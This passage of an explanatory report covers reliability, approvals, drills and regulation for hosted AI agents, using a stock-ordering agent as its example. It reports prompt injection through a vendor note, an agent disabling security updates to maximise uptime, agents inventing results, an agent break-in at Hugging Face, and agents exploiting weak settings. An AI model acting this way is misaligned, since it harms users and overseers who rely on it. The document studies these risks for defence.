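However, the facts may change during a two-day wait even if the request doesn't. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a vendor's invoice and then blocks the vendor. Its system ties each approval to the relevant facts and allows only one use, so the vendor doesn't get paid. For the stock order, a higher price, a suspended supplier or a colleague's order for the same part should all cancel the approval. The operator has to choose these facts carefully, because if any change cancelled an approval, the manager would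 have to approve the same order again and again.

A command can also do more than the user expected even when the agent runs it exactly as approved. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact Git commit command. The project contained a Git hook that added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the commit included a file that the user hadn't meant to save. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. Wang planted the hook, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects.

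Wang then built an expiring token that ties an approval to one person, agent, session, tool and set of arguments. It stopped other agents and later sessions from using the approval, but made no significant difference to the hook problem, because the command still matched the approved one exactly. To catch this problem, the software has to check the command's effect, for instance by listing the files before it saves them. For a purchase, it could compare the supplier's order preview with what the manager approved.

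Several harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks routine, but if an earlier step put individual invoices in the file, approving it would break the user's rule. The paper proposes showing the approver where the file's contents came from, based on a record of tool calls rather than the agent's explanation.

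### Changing the model during a task

A 23-day order may outlast the model that started it. If the operator switches models halfway, replay still returns the old model's answers for completed steps, and the new model runs the remaining steps. The new model continues from a conversation it didn't write, and a prompt that worked well with the old model may work less well with the new one.

The simplest policy is to keep the same model for the whole run if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, the operator can switch models between stages, such as after the supplier confirms the order and before the agent begins tracking the delivery. If the harness has stored the approved order, the new model can't alter it. The new model should receive the original task, its limits and a list of completed external actions copied directly from the log, because a summary by the old model might contain errors.

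Switching to a second provider during an outage also changes the model, so an operator who wants that backup has to test it in advance with the agent's own prompts and tools. Otherwise, the agent may stay available but become less accurate.

### Staged release and rollback

Platform Engineering recommends treating an agent's prompt, tools, model and settings as one version, because a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. In a canary release, the operator gives the new version a small share of the work and compares it with the old one. Besides speed and error rates, which a bad prompt can leave unchanged, the operator should compare completed tasks, cost per task and complaints, some of which may appear only a day later.

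The stock-ordering agent is poorly suited to a canary release because it places few orders and each takes weeks. If the new version handles a tenth of the 500 yearly orders, it will place only 50 in a year. If it gets 3% of orders wrong, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for a full year.

A better first test is to run the new version on saved quotes from several hundred past orders with its external actions turned off. An engineer can then examine every case where it chose differently from the old version. This tests the agent's choices but not how it deals with a supplier who replies unexpectedly, so a gradual release should still follow. The national cyber agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. The stock-ordering agent could first draft orders for a person to send, then send small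 orders itself, and later larger ones.

If the new version does badly, the operator should be able to restore the old one with a single command that takes effect in seconds, according to the Platform Engineering article. The command affects only later steps, so the operator still has to find the orders the bad version placed. This is a further reason to log the version at every step. Runs already in progress may also contain the bad version's summaries and plans. Changes to the workflow code need their own safeguards.

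### Practising failures

A team can't know that its recovery and stop procedures work until it tries them. The agencies recommend chaos testing, which means introducing faults on purpose. The table lists drills for the stock-ordering agent. These drills should use either a test account with a cooperative supplier or a realistic copy of the supplier's system.

| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Kill the worker after the supplier accepts the order but before the reply arrives | One order |
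| Restore the agent from a checkpoint made before the order | No second order |
| Stop the run during the approval wait, then click "approve" | No order, and a message that the run has ended |
| Raise the supplier's price after approval | A new request to the manager |
| Block the model service for two hours | The order goes out once service returns |
| Let a login in the sandbox expire | An alert before the agent's next task |
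| Tell the agent to delete its log | No deletion, and an alert |

The team should repeat these drills after each major change. It should run some without warning the on-call engineer, to test the alert and the response as well. Even a full set of drills covers only the faults that someone anticipated, so the team should add a drill after every real incident.

### Service objectives for the stock-ordering agent

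The objectives below set separate targets for the platform, which should nearly always be up, and for orders, which can often wait. The numbers are illustrative and assume 500 orders a year.

| Measure | Objective | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The platform accepts approvals and stop commands | 99.99% of the time | 53 minutes of downtime a year |
| An approved order goes out within an hour | 99.5% of orders | 2 late orders a year |
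| The order has the right part, quantity and price | 99% of orders | 5 wrong orders a year |
| Duplicate or unapproved orders | None | An investigation after any case |
| Lost records of external actions | None | No loss, even in a disaster |
| Other lost work | At most one hour's worth | Repeating a comparison of quotes |
| Someone learns that a run is stuck | Within one working day | A late order, but no empty shelf |
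| External actions cease after a stop command | Within one minute | Time for the block to reach every proxy |
| The operator settles unfinished actions after a stop | Within two working days | Time for slow requests to appear |

The one-hour objective is realistic even if the model service is available only 99.5% of the time, which allows 10.8 hours of downtime in 90 days. In a single outage of that length, only approvals that arrived in the first 9.8 hours would wait more than an hour. If approvals arrive evenly, that is 0.45% of them, just within the 0.5% allowance. Several shorter outages would make fewer orders wait that long. A stricter target would probably require a second model provider, and saving an hour matters little when the parts take three weeks to arrive.

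A year of 500 orders without a duplicate can't confirm that the agent never duplicates an order, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Drills provide stronger evidence because they focus on the moment when a duplicate is most likely, after the supplier's reply is lost. If 300 simulated lost replies produce no duplicates, the rate is probably below 1% for each lost reply. If the reply is lost for one real order in 100, that means fewer than one duplicate in 10,000 orders, provided that the supplier's live system behaves like the test version.

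The operator should decide in advance what happens when the agent misses an objective. For example, after a sixth wrong order in a year, the agent could go back to drafting orders for a person to send, until the team has found the cause.

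## What official guidance and law require

None of the main official documents on AI agents gives a figure for uptime or recovery time, so operators who want numerical targets for a hosted agent have to choose their own. Most of the documents are also voluntary. The binding rules that apply to agent providers come mainly from US state laws on the largest AI developers and from financial regulation in the EU and the UK.

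### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. No agency enforces this advice. The table lists the five kinds of risk the guidance identifies and some of the controls it recommends.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Main controls |
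|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker impersonates it | Minimum access, a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire |
| Design and configuration | The operator installs an unvetted component or leaves weak boundaries between agents | Isolation, approved tools only, a permission check on every request |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | Explicit prohibitions, adversarial testing, human approval of high-impact actions |
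| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | Resource limits, checks on outputs, fail-safe defaults |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a bad outcome to a particular agent or decision | Shared logs, clearly assigned responsibility |

One of the behavioural examples shows the risk of giving an agent an availability target. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because installing them requires a reboot. This would improve uptime but make the system easier to attack.

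The structural example, which is hypothetical, shows how a reliability fault can become a security breach. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes agents replan and pass vague subtasks to each other until the extra work strains the system. Some calls fail, an agent invents the missing results, and other agents accept them. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which returns harmful instructions and helps an attacker reach sensitive data. This is a good reason for the same team to consider outages and attacks together.

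The agencies also suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from both several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if they all use the same model, because they may miss the same problems.

Before using an agent, an organisation should consider simpler options, including dropping the process. A factory that always buys a part from one supplier may need only an ordinary program that reorders it when stock runs low, rather than an agent like Stock Replenisher.

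### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to critical systems. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, testing methods and standards mature.

The agencies' position conflicts with the hope that better engineering will make agents fit for critical work. Their strongest reason is that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Testing how an agent will respond to every email an attacker might write is much harder than testing whether a login service restores from its backup. The results on prompt injection support the agencies' caution.

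The advice is hard to apply, partly because the agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but don't say where low risk ends. A strict reading might rule out even the stock-ordering agent, because suppliers' quotes are confidential. The agencies also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and in setting approval rules for high-stakes actions, they assume that some agents will propose them.

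Grading the platform and its agents separately resolves much of the conflict, because an operator can build the platform to tier-0 standards and run only low-risk agents on it. Engineers can also lower the risk of a task by restricting what the agent can do, and they can test those restrictions like any other software.

Two of the agencies that wrote the guidance have since repeated its message. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security did so in July with *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August.

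### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February to help industry write standards, support open protocols for agents, and research agent identity and security. Its guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers ask for, so contracts could require agent providers to follow them.

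The most relevant part for operators is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use the term.) By early December, the project had published a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft for agents.

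The agent overlays could eventually fill a gap. SP 800-53 already contains controls for backups, contingency plans and system recovery, and NIST says the overlays will protect availability as well as confidentiality and integrity. It is still unknown whether they will deal with problems specific to agents, such as a run that repeats an order after being restored.

The agent-identity project is also at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a concept paper in February that drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The conference listing describes a demonstration project as planned, but in November the NCCoE was still asking whether a demonstration would be the best approach, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center has published a summary of the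 comments and is still accepting more.

In the meantime, NIST's staff have discussed agent security in a series of blog posts. In one, based on the public comments, they warn developers against reverting to outdated security practices in the rush to deploy agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy should give later standards a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set requirements.

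### US advice on incidents

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

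The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. An unauthorised payment could qualify, but not if a hostile email caused it, because an attacker's prompt injection counts as an instruction under the definition. That payment could still be a cybersecurity incident. An operator therefore needs procedures for both kinds of incident, and may not know at first which it is dealing with.

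Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak settings. They recommend using single-use machines where possible, limiting communication between agents, and having a way to block or end an agent's activity quickly. They also recommend notifying the government and affected parties, and sharing information publicly.

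Recovery here means checking and strengthening containment before agents resume, which can conflict with a tier-0 restoration target. Durable execution normally restarts a run as soon as a healthy worker is available. This is useful after a crash, but after a control incident it could restart the same agent before anyone has fixed the weakness it exploited. A platform should therefore be able to suspend automatic recovery for selected runs while keeping it on for the rest.

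### Australia's standard and the CNCF checklist

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has extended its technical standard for AI in government to cover agents, adding eight statements with 25 criteria between them. Seven of the criteria concern decision points and approvals, which suggests that uncontrolled execution was a major worry. Others cover governance, memory, data flows, testing and monitoring.

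For shutdown, the extension refers to an existing part of the standard. Agencies should have kill switches, rollback and a secure way to retire an agent, so that they can halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. None of the statements sets a time limit for doing so. The agency presents the extension as best-practice guidance for government bodies, so it doesn't directly bind a private company that hosts agents.

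The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) has written a checklist for engineers who run agents on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Of the documents covered here, it has the most practical advice on availability. Its recommendations are to keep a minimum number of copies of a service running during upgrades, spread copies across machines or data centres, add capacity when demand rises, and decide in advance which work can continue if a model or the access-control system becomes unreachable.

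According to the checklist, an agent can use its user's identity if it should stop working when the user logs out, but it needs its own if it acts independently or continues after the session ends. By this test, nearly every hosted agent needs its own identity.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) has a voluntary checklist which recommends that agents retry failed calls and stop calling services that keep failing, but it doesn't explain which actions are safe to retry. If a team followed the checklist, its agent could still order the same parts twice because the reply to the first order was lost. The checklist sets no availability target.

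### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

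These duties are binding, but they fall on companies that develop frontier models, so a company that only hosts agents built on someone else's model probably has none. SB 53 also covers only very serious incidents, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A two-day outage or a duplicate order would not qualify by itself.

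A short deadline is also of limited use if the developer doesn't recognise an incident. One OpenAI team, for example, noticed warning signs weeks before the company identified its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could affect how the companies run their agents, but the announced steps don't include a target for uptime or recovery.

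### Financial rules that can reach agent providers

Financial regulators have more direct powers over reliability. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms use, regulators can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They made their first designations in November 2025, using the firms' records of their suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

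The EU's list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Each company on the list gets a lead overseer from one of the three European supervisory authorities. These authorities can assess the company's risk management, including its procedures for incident reporting, subcontracting and security (Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*, 2025).

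DORA can apply to an agent provider that has not been designated as critical. Any outside company that supplies software or cloud computing to a financial firm counts as a technology provider, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to include precise performance targets and the provider to have tested contingency plans. The financial firm must also set recovery time and recovery point objectives for its functions. A company whose agents process a bank's payments could face binding availability and recovery terms, although DORA lets the firms set the numbers.

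The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. The Treasury can designate a company only if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, and oversight covers only what the company supplies to the financial sector (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The test for designation resembles the operational sense of tier 0 because both depend on how much else would fail.

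According to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, designated companies must follow six fundamental rules and more detailed rules on operational resilience. They must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service that the financial system relies on, but the law, like DORA, does not specify that level.

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links concern about dependence on a few suppliers to an October 2025 cloud outage that affected many financial firms. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. No specialist AI company is among the first four critical third parties, but one may be added later. The committee later welcomed the first designations and said the government may need to consider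 specific AI firms as the financial sector uses more AI. Linklaters expects further designations over time (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026).

Google and Microsoft also sell AI models and agents, so regulators could come to oversee some agent services through companies they have already designated. When an independent agent company rents servers from Amazon, regulators oversee Amazon's resilience but not the agent company's. The agent company's software for storing session logs and credentials may be the weaker part of the service.

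### Where the gaps are

The documents written for agents cover isolation, identity and how to stop an agent, but give no figures for availability or recovery. The financial rules, which contain nothing specific to agents, do require such figures. The largest gap is durability, because none of the requirements below obliges an operator to keep a record of external actions that survives a crash, or to prevent a resumed run from repeating those actions. A manufacturer that relies on a hosted agent should therefore put both requirements in its contract with the provider, along with availability and recovery targets.

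The table leaves out NIST's agent overlays and the White House accord's minimum standards, which are still to come.

| Document | Availability | Recovery | Isolation | Identity | Stopping | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance (voluntary) | Partial service during faults, no figure | Rollback and tested response plans, no time limit | Separate zones for high-risk agents | A separate identity for each agent | Human interruption during a task | Shared threat information, no deadline |
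| US incident practices (voluntary) | Not among the ten practices | Containment check before agents resume | Single-use machines and network limits | Minimum access | Rapid blocking and shutdown | Government, affected parties and the public |
| Australian standard (guidance for government bodies) | Not among the agent statements | Return to the last safe state, no time limit | Controls on tools and data flows | Access controls | Kill switches | Not among the agent statements |
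| CNCF checklist (voluntary) | Spare copies and added capacity, no figure | Retries, no time limit | Separate environments and networks | A unique, short-lived identity | No shutdown procedure | Internal logs only |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (binding on frontier developers) | None | None | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework | Left to the developer's framework | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
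| DORA (binding on financial firms, and on providers through contracts or designation) | Targets in contracts for critical functions | Recovery objectives and tested contingency plans | General security rules | General security rules | Nothing specific to agents | Financial firms report major incidents |
| UK critical third parties regime (binding on designated companies) | A maximum level of disruption, set by the company | Recovery within that maximum | General security rules | General security rules | Nothing specific to agents | Designated companies report incidents to regulators |
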